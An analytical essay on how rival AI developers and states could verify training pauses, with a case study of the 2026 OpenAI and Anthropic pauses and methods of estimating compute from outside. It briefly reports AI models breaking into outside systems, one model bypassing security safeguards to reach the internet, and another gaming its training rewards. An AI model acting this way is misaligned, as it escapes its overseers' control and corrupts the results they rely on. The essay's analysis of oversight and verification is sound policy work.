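Evidence is better when a deceiver would have trouble producing it. Jervis built a theory around this in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which extended Schelling's work on bargaining. According to Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, he distinguished signals from indices. A deceiver can send a signal as easily as an honest party can. An index is behaviour that is too hard to fake, or too closely tied to what the actor is. A company's statement that it has stopped training is a signal, while the electricity its data centre uses is closer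 to an index.

An index loses some of its value when the other side knows it is being watched. A company that expected rivals to track the power consumption of its main site could put a secret run at another site. Snyder notes that Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices.

Economists have a related idea, the costly signal, and Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets supplied the standard example. Employers cannot see directly who is able, but able people find it easier to get a degree. Suppose that graduates earn 2 units more, and that getting a degree takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of pay for an able person and 3 for a less able person. Only the able will enrol, so employers can treat the degree as evidence of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful.

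Yoder points out that for a signal to be credible, sending it must hurt a dishonest party but need not hurt an honest one. He also argues that reassuring a rival is harder than convincing it that one will fight. Gestures of reassurance often leave even an honest state more vulnerable, so honest states hesitate to make them, and dishonest states then have fewer gestures to imitate. An AI developer that slows down to reassure its competitors runs a similar risk.

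It also matters when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on what it does next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costs in this way:

| | Paid whatever the sender does | Depends on what the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs: a company leaves chips idle this month | Reducible costs: it deposits money and gets it back if it keeps its promise |
| Paid later | Installment costs: it commits to paying for outside inspectors for years | Tied hands: it makes a public pledge and loses its reputation if it breaks it |

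Quek wrote mainly about threats between states, and the AI examples are not his. In his experiments, three of the four kinds of cost made a sender more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low.

Sunk costs may fail to reassure a rival because a deceptive sender can have as much reason to pay them as an honest one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state would pay any sunk cost that an honest one would, since it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is strong enough to attack. Their argument concerns restraint in using AI, but it also applies to training. A developer with a secret run could find an expensive show of idleness worth paying for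 if its rivals slowed down in response. Evidence of a halt is more convincing when a developer with a secret run could not produce it, or could do so only at much greater expense.

### Four kinds of evidence, ranked

By that standard, announcements are the easiest to fake. A company that is short of chips, one whose run has failed and one with a secret run can all publish the same statement. Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk. A public announcement is somewhat better because the company may suffer if it is exposed as false. A precise one, such as "We will not begin pretraining before 1 March", is better still, because "we are proceeding carefully" is too vague to turn out to be untrue. Still, the penalty matters only if outsiders are likely to discover the lie. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced their 2026 pauses publicly, so they at least put their reputations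 at stake.

A company would not normally forgo revenue just to make an announcement of restraint look sincere. But outsiders can see only that the company isn't selling a new model, not what the model would have earned or whether there was a model worth selling. A company also loses revenue when a training run fails, or when it withholds a finished model without limiting training.

Idle hardware is harder to fake because it is physical and expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a company with that budget left a tenth of its capacity unused for six weeks, it would waste around $450 million. Working chips that sit idle with power available also rule out a shortage or a shift to RL or inference. But the company may be between runs or recovering from a failed one, and idle chips at one site don't show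 what is happening at others.

A developer that has genuinely postponed a training run will seldom leave its data centers idle, though. Chips are so scarce that it would normally give the capacity to its customers or to smaller experiments. Rivals who accepted only idle data centers as evidence of restraint would miss most genuine cases.

Records opened to an inspector are the hardest of the four kinds of evidence to fake, provided that the inspector chooses which ones to read. A secret run leaves traces in chip job logs, purchase orders, electricity bills and months of messages between engineers. To hide it, a company would have to alter all of these consistently and rely on its staff to keep quiet. Records are also the only kind of evidence that bears directly on motive. Messages written before a pause can show that managers had the chips and a working plan but decided to wait, and they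 are stronger evidence than explanations written afterwards.

Records from known sites cannot prove that no unknown site exists. Patell and Guest make the same point about ruling out secret AI systems, which they think might require tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country. A company that opens genuine records may also fail to convince a rival that expects a trick. In October 1941 a Soviet spy in London obtained the secret British report concluding that a uranium bomb was feasible. Holloway says in his Nuclear Museum interview that Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected that his British spies' material was too good to be true, and that Moscow did nothing with the report for months. About a year later Igor Kurchatov, a physicist who could judge the science, saw the report and concluded that very good physicists had written it.

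## The training pauses of 2026 and what outsiders could confirm

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training twice in the second half of 2026. Almost everything outsiders know about the four pauses comes from the companies themselves, through blog posts, press briefings, two essays and a securities filing. Most of this is the easiest kind of evidence to fake, but the documents differ in how precise they are, how late they appeared and what consequences the company would face if they were false.

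### OpenAI's two weeks in August

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The first public word of a slowdown came on 7 August, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. It said it would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

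In its post on 18 August, OpenAI described its two-week pause in RL in the past tense. The hold on its largest planned RL run was still in force, and OpenAI gave no date for lifting it. It first wanted more evidence of alignment (that its models behave as intended), but did not say how much would be enough. Many jobs involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

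Forlini adds that OpenAI had already committed to a pause of this kind in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Publishing such a rule in advance helps outsiders work out why a company paused, because they already know what should trigger a pause. However, OpenAI itself ran the tests that triggered this pause, and its account of its motives was a little muddled. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its post listed the hack first among the developments that had made the work more urgent.

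Nobody has published a figure for what the pause cost. OpenAI wrote only of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing to investigate the hack, which is a separate and small expense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $9 billion on research computing in 2025, or about $25 million a day. The new monitoring will cost more over time, since OpenAI expects it to add roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers.

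The monitoring will also cause pauses. OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Even an outsider with a live view of OpenAI's chips would then have to distinguish brief safety stops from crashes and from the start of a longer pause.

### What Anthropic had already paused

A day after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training.

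Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released. It did so after learning that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. During the pause, engineers built a classifier, a program to detect attempts to evade an environment's limits. When the post was published, only some environments were still paused, pending human review or a better classifier.

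Anthropic gave no start or end date, but its pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, so it must have begun before 19 August. Anyone who read Axios that day would have concluded that Anthropic was training as usual, although it had already stopped part of its RL. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's, but a competitor that wanted to know whether anyone else was slowing down would still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

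Some of the press then overstated the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, which suggests that all such training had stopped. A rival relying on news reports would have underestimated Anthropic's restraint in August and overestimated it in September.

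In the same post, Anthropic revealed two earlier interventions. In February it threw away three days of RL on a model called Mythos Preview, which had begun to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier saved copy. In April it froze all changes to its main RL environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than a tenth of the environments for problems and put those back only after repairing them. The post came out about six months after the first intervention and about four months after the second.

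The February rollback and the April freeze both put safety before speed, but neither would have been easy to notice at the time, even with access to electricity readings. In February the chips ran for three days and then ran again to replace the lost work, so the company used more computation than it would have without the rollback. The April freeze covered changes to the environments and did not in itself require any chip to stop.

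### OpenAI's second halt

In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions this in a single sentence on 30 November and links to an essay published that day by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Lotz gives the reason for the delay but does not say which runs stopped, for how long, or whether or when they resumed.

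This delay is easy to confuse with a separate event at OpenAI. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt restricted the model's release, not its training. Someone who confused the two events might take the missing product as proof that training had stopped, or its eventual release as proof that training had resumed.

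### Anthropic's delay from November to January

Anthropic first disclosed its largest delay to investors in its S-1, the registration statement that a company must file before selling shares to the American public, which describes its business and risks. In the filing, made public on 26 October, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model to strengthen its protection against theft of its weights and other intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The software blog Tech Trenches quotes the stated length of the delay as "for more than a month".

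Dario Amodei gave a fuller account on 30 November in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He wrote that the move from November to January meant a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by January, as reported in Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

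If the filing and the essay describe the same delay, this is the only one of the four pauses that outsiders are known to have heard about before it took effect. Tech Trenches assumes they describe the same delay, and the lengths are consistent. The reasons differ slightly, because the filing mentions only protecting the weights, while the essay also mentions alignment. The filing also confused some readers. NDTV's report opens by saying that Anthropic had "paused" training for more than a month, although by Amodei's dates the run was not due to begin until November.

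Amodei dates the delay only by month, from November to January, so it could have lasted anywhere from 32 days (30 November to 1 January) to 91 days (1 November to 31 January). Only his "at least six weeks" narrows that range, by raising the minimum to 42 days.

Anthropic gave more detail about how it used the time. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These claims would be harder to invent than a date because so many employees would know if they were false. They are evidence that Anthropic took security seriously that autumn, but it could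 have done so while training on schedule.

### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

The essay also introduced a rule that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the wait might get longer.

Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach of the 14-day wait, because it starts when training ends and companies do not usually announce that. For example, Simon Willison guessed that OpenAI's staff had begun using its Astra model in late July, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* suggests that the British government's AI Security Institute was still testing it before release about a month later. A 14-day wait could begin and end in a gap like that before anyone outside the company knew the model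 was finished.

The exemption makes the rule even harder to check. Engineers who use a new model to find faults in the code that runs their training jobs are improving security, but they may also be making the next run faster. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides whether such work is exempt. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge, but according to the blog, the essay contains no commitment to have anyone check the 14 days or to publish a log of which jobs used the model.

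Side by side, the four pauses look like this:

| | What the company limited | What continued | When outsiders learned | Support from outside the company | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL on models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned RL run, with no end date | Smaller training runs, tests, other research, products | In general terms on 7 August; in detail on 18 August, when the two weeks were over | Outside groups analysed the hack, which is a separate matter | "Great cost", with no figure |
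| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks | Other RL, pretraining, products | 31 August, when most of the RL had resumed | METR, a non-profit evaluator, was to review the incidents; the S-1 repeats the claim | No figure |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most powerful models, for a length Lotz does not give | Not specified by Lotz | By 30 November | None that Lotz mentions | OpenAI acknowledged a competitive cost |
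| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Smaller research projects, product releases | 26 October in the S-1; 30 November with dates | None for the dates; the S-1 carries legal liability | A possible loss of revenue and lead, with no figure |

### A delay that nobody outside could see

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the delay from November to January, because outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see pretraining begin. Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the change to it. The company also decides when its safeguards are good enough, and therefore when the delay ends.

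The details mostly suggest that outsiders could not have confirmed the delay. An accountant studying Anthropic's bills would not find it, because the company has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $252 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. METR had people working inside Anthropic that autumn, but according to Tech Trenches they finished on 29 October, before the month in which the run had been due to start.

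In its August post, Anthropic distinguished between pacing within one company, which it described as a series of decisions to put safety before speed, and pacing across the industry, which it said should be verifiable. It presented its own pauses as pacing within one company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

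Tech Trenches also argues that the timing is suspicious. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and published the essay 11 days later, and the blog finds that earlier warnings also came close to product launches and financial events. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had so many such events. Besides listing its shares, it launched models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November, and filed publicly on 26 October. Of the 91 days from the start of September to the end of November, 80 fell within 11 days of at least one of these five events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked just as suspicious.

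The blog's point about products is stronger. Customers received Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that autumn, and the only training delayed was for a model they had never seen. Anthropic also held back the general release of some newer models. But a company can keep releasing models for months after it stops pretraining, so people who believed in the pause and people who doubted it would have expected the same pattern of releases.

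Share prices are no better a guide. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A delay that investors thought expensive should have lowered the price, but index funds had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding the company. Tech Trenches concedes that it cannot separate the effect of that buying from the effect of the delay. Investors had also known the outline of the delay since October.

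A real delay would probably still cost Anthropic sales, because more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Rivals can't use lost sales as proof of a delay, though, because they can't tell whether Anthropic has lost any.

### How far the legal risk reaches

The best reply to the sceptics is that Anthropic disclosed the delay in its S-1, the registration statement for its public offering. American law lets people who buy shares in an offering sue the company over a materially false statement in that document, without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares. Even Tech Trenches accepts that the company must have moved something, because lying would have been so risky.

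According to NDTV, the S-1 also mentions Anthropic's pause of higher-risk RL environments, so the legal risk attached to the filing supports the claims about only two of the four pauses. OpenAI had no prospectus because it was still private and did not plan to list before 2027. The 14-day rule came after the filing.

The wording is also loose. A delay of five weeks would satisfy "more than a month", and the passages that NDTV and Tech Trenches report don't rule out large experiments in the meantime. The statement also concerns a decision that managers had made by late October. If they had changed their minds and begun pretraining in early December, the S-1 would still have been accurate when Anthropic filed it. The essay's January date has some legal backing too, because Anthropic was listed by then and securities fraud rules applied to its chief executive. But shareholders who sued over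 the essay would have to show that Amodei knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

A further weakness is that securities law protects investors, whose interests differ from those of a competitor. Suppose Anthropic had secretly begun pretraining in November as first planned. When this came out, shareholders would learn that the next model was further along than they had thought. They might still lose money if the scandal drove away customers or brought in regulators, and the authorities could punish a false filing even if nobody had lost money. But shareholders would have a more obvious case if Anthropic had hidden a real delay and the share price fell when it came out. The law therefore gives a company a stronger reason to admit a delay than to avoid exaggerating one, while a rival deciding whether to slow down needs protection against exaggeration.

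All of this depends on somebody finding out. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, and a lawsuit could force it to hand over internal records, but that might take years. The S-1 is good evidence that Anthropic's managers had decided on a delay by 26 October, but much weaker evidence that the chips were still doing other work in December.

### How the rivals behaved

Neither company is known to have said that it was pausing because the other had. Anthropic came closest when it wrote that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack had prompted its own investigation in July and persuaded it to strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it tests models. But Anthropic was responding to the hack rather than to OpenAI's pause, and it began its own pause before OpenAI announced the two-week halt in RL.

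After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours, and that some in the industry thought it had directly caused both companies' pauses. The dates make that doubtful for at least some of the restrictions, since OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters immediately after the hack. The letter may have made both companies more eager to publicise what they had done.

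KTVU's timeline records that Google and Meta models had also broken into other companies' systems, but it lists no training pause by either company. Chinese developers also kept competing. By late October, Moonshot was selling Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Yeni Safak.

OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 the day after it disclosed its RL pause, and OpenAI had released Astra by September. Astra's launch seems to have hurt Anthropic. Anthropic's financial advisers wanted to postpone its share sale so that it could show investors how well it had performed after the launch, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. In September, a competitor would have seen both companies talking about slowing down while taking customers from each other.

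In February, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Firstpost reported. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would pace itself only if the whole industry did. Yet the same filing disclosed a delay that Anthropic had undertaken alone. The company seems to have been willing to delay for weeks by itself, but not to promise in advance that it would delay longer.

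The November delay also included no offer for rivals to respond to. It depended only on Anthropic's own progress on safety, whereas in June Anthropic had offered to slow down if every competitor did. Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But Tech Trenches points out that they named no threshold, timetable or enforcer, and Lotz does not report any offer from them to match the delay.

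Amodei thinks good practices spread through hiring. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary on the essay, he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. If he is right, a pause could influence a rival that couldn't verify it, as long as the engineers both companies want to hire believed it was real. But the rival could satisfy those engineers by announcing a pause of its own. Nolan thought the two companies were already competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers.

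### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023, more than 1,000 people, including OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, as Contrary Research recounts. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk founded a competitor, xAI, the same year.

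The letter had some of the features that Schelling looked for. It proposed one rule for everybody, with a fixed length and a well-known model as the reference point. But OpenAI had not published how much computing GPT-4 used, so other companies could not have known exactly what the limit was.

OpenAI may have kept to part of the moratorium by accident. In April 2023 Altman dismissed much of the letter but said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Outsiders that spring could not have distinguished a company that had agreed to the moratorium from one that was not ready for its next big run.

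By 2026 the companies were restricting their own training, but each restricted a different activity for a different length of time. The longest delay whose length was published was about a quarter of what the 2023 letter had asked for. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had more influence over frontier training than most of the 2023 signatories, but they asked for less. "Pacing the Frontier" called for a means of slowing down if it became necessary and set no date on which anyone had to stop.

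## Estimating a rival's training from outside

A competitor that distrusted the companies' accounts of their 2026 pauses could try to estimate how much they were training. Analysts already do this for finished models without the developer's help, by calculating either how much arithmetic the model must have required or how much the developer's chips could have done. These estimates are good enough to show which companies can compete at the frontier, but usually too rough and too late to show that one of them has slowed down.

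### Two formulas for training compute

If outsiders know how a model was built, they can count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. Passing one token forwards through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six. A model with a trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 3 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). This calculation is for dense models, which use all their weights on every token. For the many newer models that use only some of their weights on each token, only the weights used are counted.

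In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, the group prefers this method when it has the details. Frontier developers seldom publish them, so outsiders often have to start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. They fall short because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who described both methods in an early guide, suggested assuming 30% for large language models, and Epoch AI now gives 30% to 50% as typical of large runs. Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

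100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is a little over three-fifths of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

An outsider would not know these inputs exactly. Suppose the company uses between 70,000 and 140,000 chips, utilisation is between 30% and 50%, and the run lasts between 60 and 120 days. The lowest values together give 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the highest give 7.3 × 10²⁶, almost seven times as much. If the three errors are unrelated, they will partly cancel, and the true figure is more likely to be between 1.8 and 5.4 × 10²⁶, within a factor of about 1.7 of the central estimate. Peak speed is also uncertain because it depends on the number format. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the format can make the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

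Analysts have little data to narrow these ranges. When Epoch AI studied what drove the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. The hardware figures for GPT-4 came from leaked data, which, according to Transformer, suggested that OpenAI had used around 25,000 older chips, each about a third as fast as an H100, for 90 to 100 days. At 30% to 40% utilisation, that comes to between 2 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

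Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each entry in its database. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels the estimate "Speculative". Taken literally, that label means the model could have used anything from a quarter as much training compute as GPT-4 to nine times as much as Grok 4.

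With errors this large, an outsider could notice only drastic restraint. If a developer that could manage 10²⁷ FLOP stopped at 10²⁶, a "Confident" estimate would reveal the gap, but a "Likely" one might not. A slower pace would be much harder to notice. Even with estimates accurate to within a factor of 1.7, an outsider would need about two and a half years to tell fourfold yearly growth from the industry's fivefold. The industry's rate is also uncertain, with Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval running from fourfold to sixfold a year, so fourfold growth is at the bottom of the range.

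### Capacity, use and purpose

Evidence about a rival's chips can bear on their capacity (how much they could compute), their use (how heavily they are used) or their purpose (what they are used for). Judging whether the rival is limiting its training depends mainly on knowing their purpose, but most of the evidence is about capacity. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Evidence | What it mainly measures | When it arrives | How it goes wrong |
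|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Capacity | Days to months after a change on the ground | Analysts misidentify the cooling equipment or can't see it |
| Thermal images | Use | Within days, if somebody orders one | Some cooling systems give off little visible heat |
| Power contracts and permits | Planned capacity | Often before building starts | Plans change, and some sites generate their own power |
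| Chip sales and customs records | Capacity | A month or more after the quarter ends | Buyers rent chips out or smuggle them |
| Company accounts | Spending | Weeks to months after the quarter ends | Bills may be due whether or not the chips run |
| Published model details | Past use | At release or never | Developers leave out the important figures |
| Benchmark results | Past use, indirectly | Around release | Better methods look like more compute |
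| Staff movements | Purpose | Weeks to months | Moves inside a company leave little public trace |
| State intelligence | Potentially all three | Hours to years | The target deceives, or analysts misread what they have |

Satellites are useful because AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites need cooling equipment outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts identify the chillers and cooling towers, count them and measure their fans. From this they estimate how much heat the site can remove, and so how much power its computers can draw. They then estimate the number of chips from that power and the chip models the owner was probably buying at the time. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied about 210 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

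About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives the range of 70,000 to 140,000 chips in the example. Some errors are larger. Analysts at first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for another type and got 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

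Satellite images are good for checking companies' claims about construction. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork was still not clearly finished in August.

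Once a site is running, photographs reveal much less. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of it, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The site has the computing power of about 276,000 H100s, enough to complete the 3 × 10²⁶ run in the example in about 33 days. Yet when Epoch AI examined an image from 15 June, it found no major changes since February, apart from some solar panels beside the building.

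Thermal images come closer to measuring use. The British company SatVu (2025) published one of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas at 3.5-metre resolution. Its second satellite, launched in March 2026, detected reduced activity at an Indian oil refinery, according to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*. Drones can get closer. On 21 January 2026 SynMax, an American firm that sells thermal surveys, found a Texas data centre building in operation, although industry records gave its start date as 28 February. But on a flight over a Microsoft site in August, SynMax found a finished building with no external sign of heat, which it attributed to a different type of cooling. A building that looks cold may therefore be working normally. Both companies have an interest in publicising their successes. Neither method distinguishes training from inference.

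Analysts can use permits and power contracts to check what they see. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application often lists the generators' number and capacity. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power per building at one of OpenAI's sites in Abilene, Texas, each drawn from different kinds of evidence. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

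Grid records can miss a site that makes its own electricity. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports about 1,300 MW of generating capacity at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's larger site, and lists grid power only for Colossus 1. But generators are visible from the air, and by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, where the company had permission for 15. Contracts and permits cover what a site may draw, which can differ from its actual consumption. Utilities meter that consumption but don't normally share a customer's readings with its competitors.

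Tracking chip sales gives a broader view than searching for buildings. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Broadcom had shipped twice as much computing power in the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter as in the second. Epoch AI published the figure about five weeks after the quarter ended and assumes that chips take a further quarter to install, so outsiders may have learned of this capacity before it was working. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports, based on Epoch AI's data, that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

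The owner of a data centre is often not its user, as Colossus 1 shows. Epoch AI now separately estimates how much computing five leading developers use, accounting for rented chips (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). These estimates are annual or quarterly and have wide margins of error, and an Epoch AI analyst has admitted to not having "a great estimate" for each of the five. Company accounts show spending, but a bill for reserved capacity stays the same if a run stops. Even a direct remark about cost leaves a wide range for the computing used. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimated from this that the training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

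If a developer publishes neither the model's size nor its hardware, analysts can estimate its training compute from benchmark results. They plot the scores of models whose training compute they know, fit a curve, and read off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The method is particularly poor at detecting restraint, because a developer that halved its training compute and doubled its efficiency would get the same score as before, and therefore the same estimate.

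Staff movements are among the few public clues to purpose. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people to safety and security work in November fits its account of a delay, but outsiders know of it because Amodei announced it. Job advertisements and online profiles may show whom a company is hiring, but an engineer's move from pretraining to security within the company need not appear in either.

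### What a halted run would look like

A halted training run could be hard to detect from a large company's total power use. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 MW, so a run on 100,000 would need about 100 MW. At the same rate, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, would draw about 1,700 MW. If a company with that fleet halts the run, moves four-fifths of the chips to other work and leaves the rest idle, its total consumption falls by 20 MW, or just over 1%. Even if all 100,000 chips went idle, the drop would be only 6%, far smaller than the usual error in an estimate of what a site can draw.

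An observer could do better by taking the same measurement at the same site every day, because a constant error does not hide a change. If the company had put the whole run in one building and left the chips idle after stopping, repeated thermal images might well show the building cooling down. But the chips would seldom stay idle, since even the company's own researchers could use much of the capacity. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at its public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

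The pattern of power use might still change. A large training run synchronizes thousands of chips, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, whereas power use for customer inference varies with the time of day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that such measurements may be able to distinguish development from deployment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be difficult when a government is trying to disguise the work. A rival company would also need a meter on the site's power supply. Satellite photographs can't replace the meter, and a two-week pause like OpenAI's could easily fall between two photographs.

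Anthropic's delay from November to January is even harder to detect, because the run had not started and there was no computing load to shut off. Even daily thermal images of every Anthropic site would show busy chips both before and after the planned start date.

Satellite images can show a halt in construction, as they did when Microsoft stopped work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. Outsiders can also rule out training at an unfinished site with some confidence. When Epoch AI looked at a planned OpenAI data centre in New Mexico in June 2026, it saw no completed roofs or active cooling and concluded that nothing there was running yet.

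A developer that wanted rivals to see its restraint could stop building data centers. This would be a real sacrifice, since the computing capacity of the largest single site has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a company whose site matched the record when it stopped would have only a quarter of the record capacity 14 months later. But the company could still train on the chips it already had. Large sites can take almost two years to go from empty land to operation, so the effect on training might not appear for a year or more. Builders also stop because they lack money or a grid connection, so outsiders might not be able to tell whether a halt was deliberate restraint. A company can also expand without building, as Anthropic did when it signed a contract to take over Colossus 1.

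### When one state watches another

A government observing a rival state is less likely to be confused by deals between companies, because it doesn't matter which company rents from which if the government wants to know what the whole country could train. But a pause by one company would do little to reassure it if the same chips could go to another company or a government project, so it needs to know what every large site is being used for.

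Public evidence is thinner for Chinese sites than for American ones. Epoch AI's database consists mostly of American sites, partly because many American permits are online, where a Chinese analyst can read them as easily as anyone else. For Colossus 1, Epoch AI had company disclosures and regulatory filings as well as satellite images. For a large site in Inner Mongolia, it had images, its cooling model and estimates of which chips were available, and its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the chips are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance. It would therefore be easier for China to confirm American restraint in building data centres than for the United States to confirm Chinese restraint.

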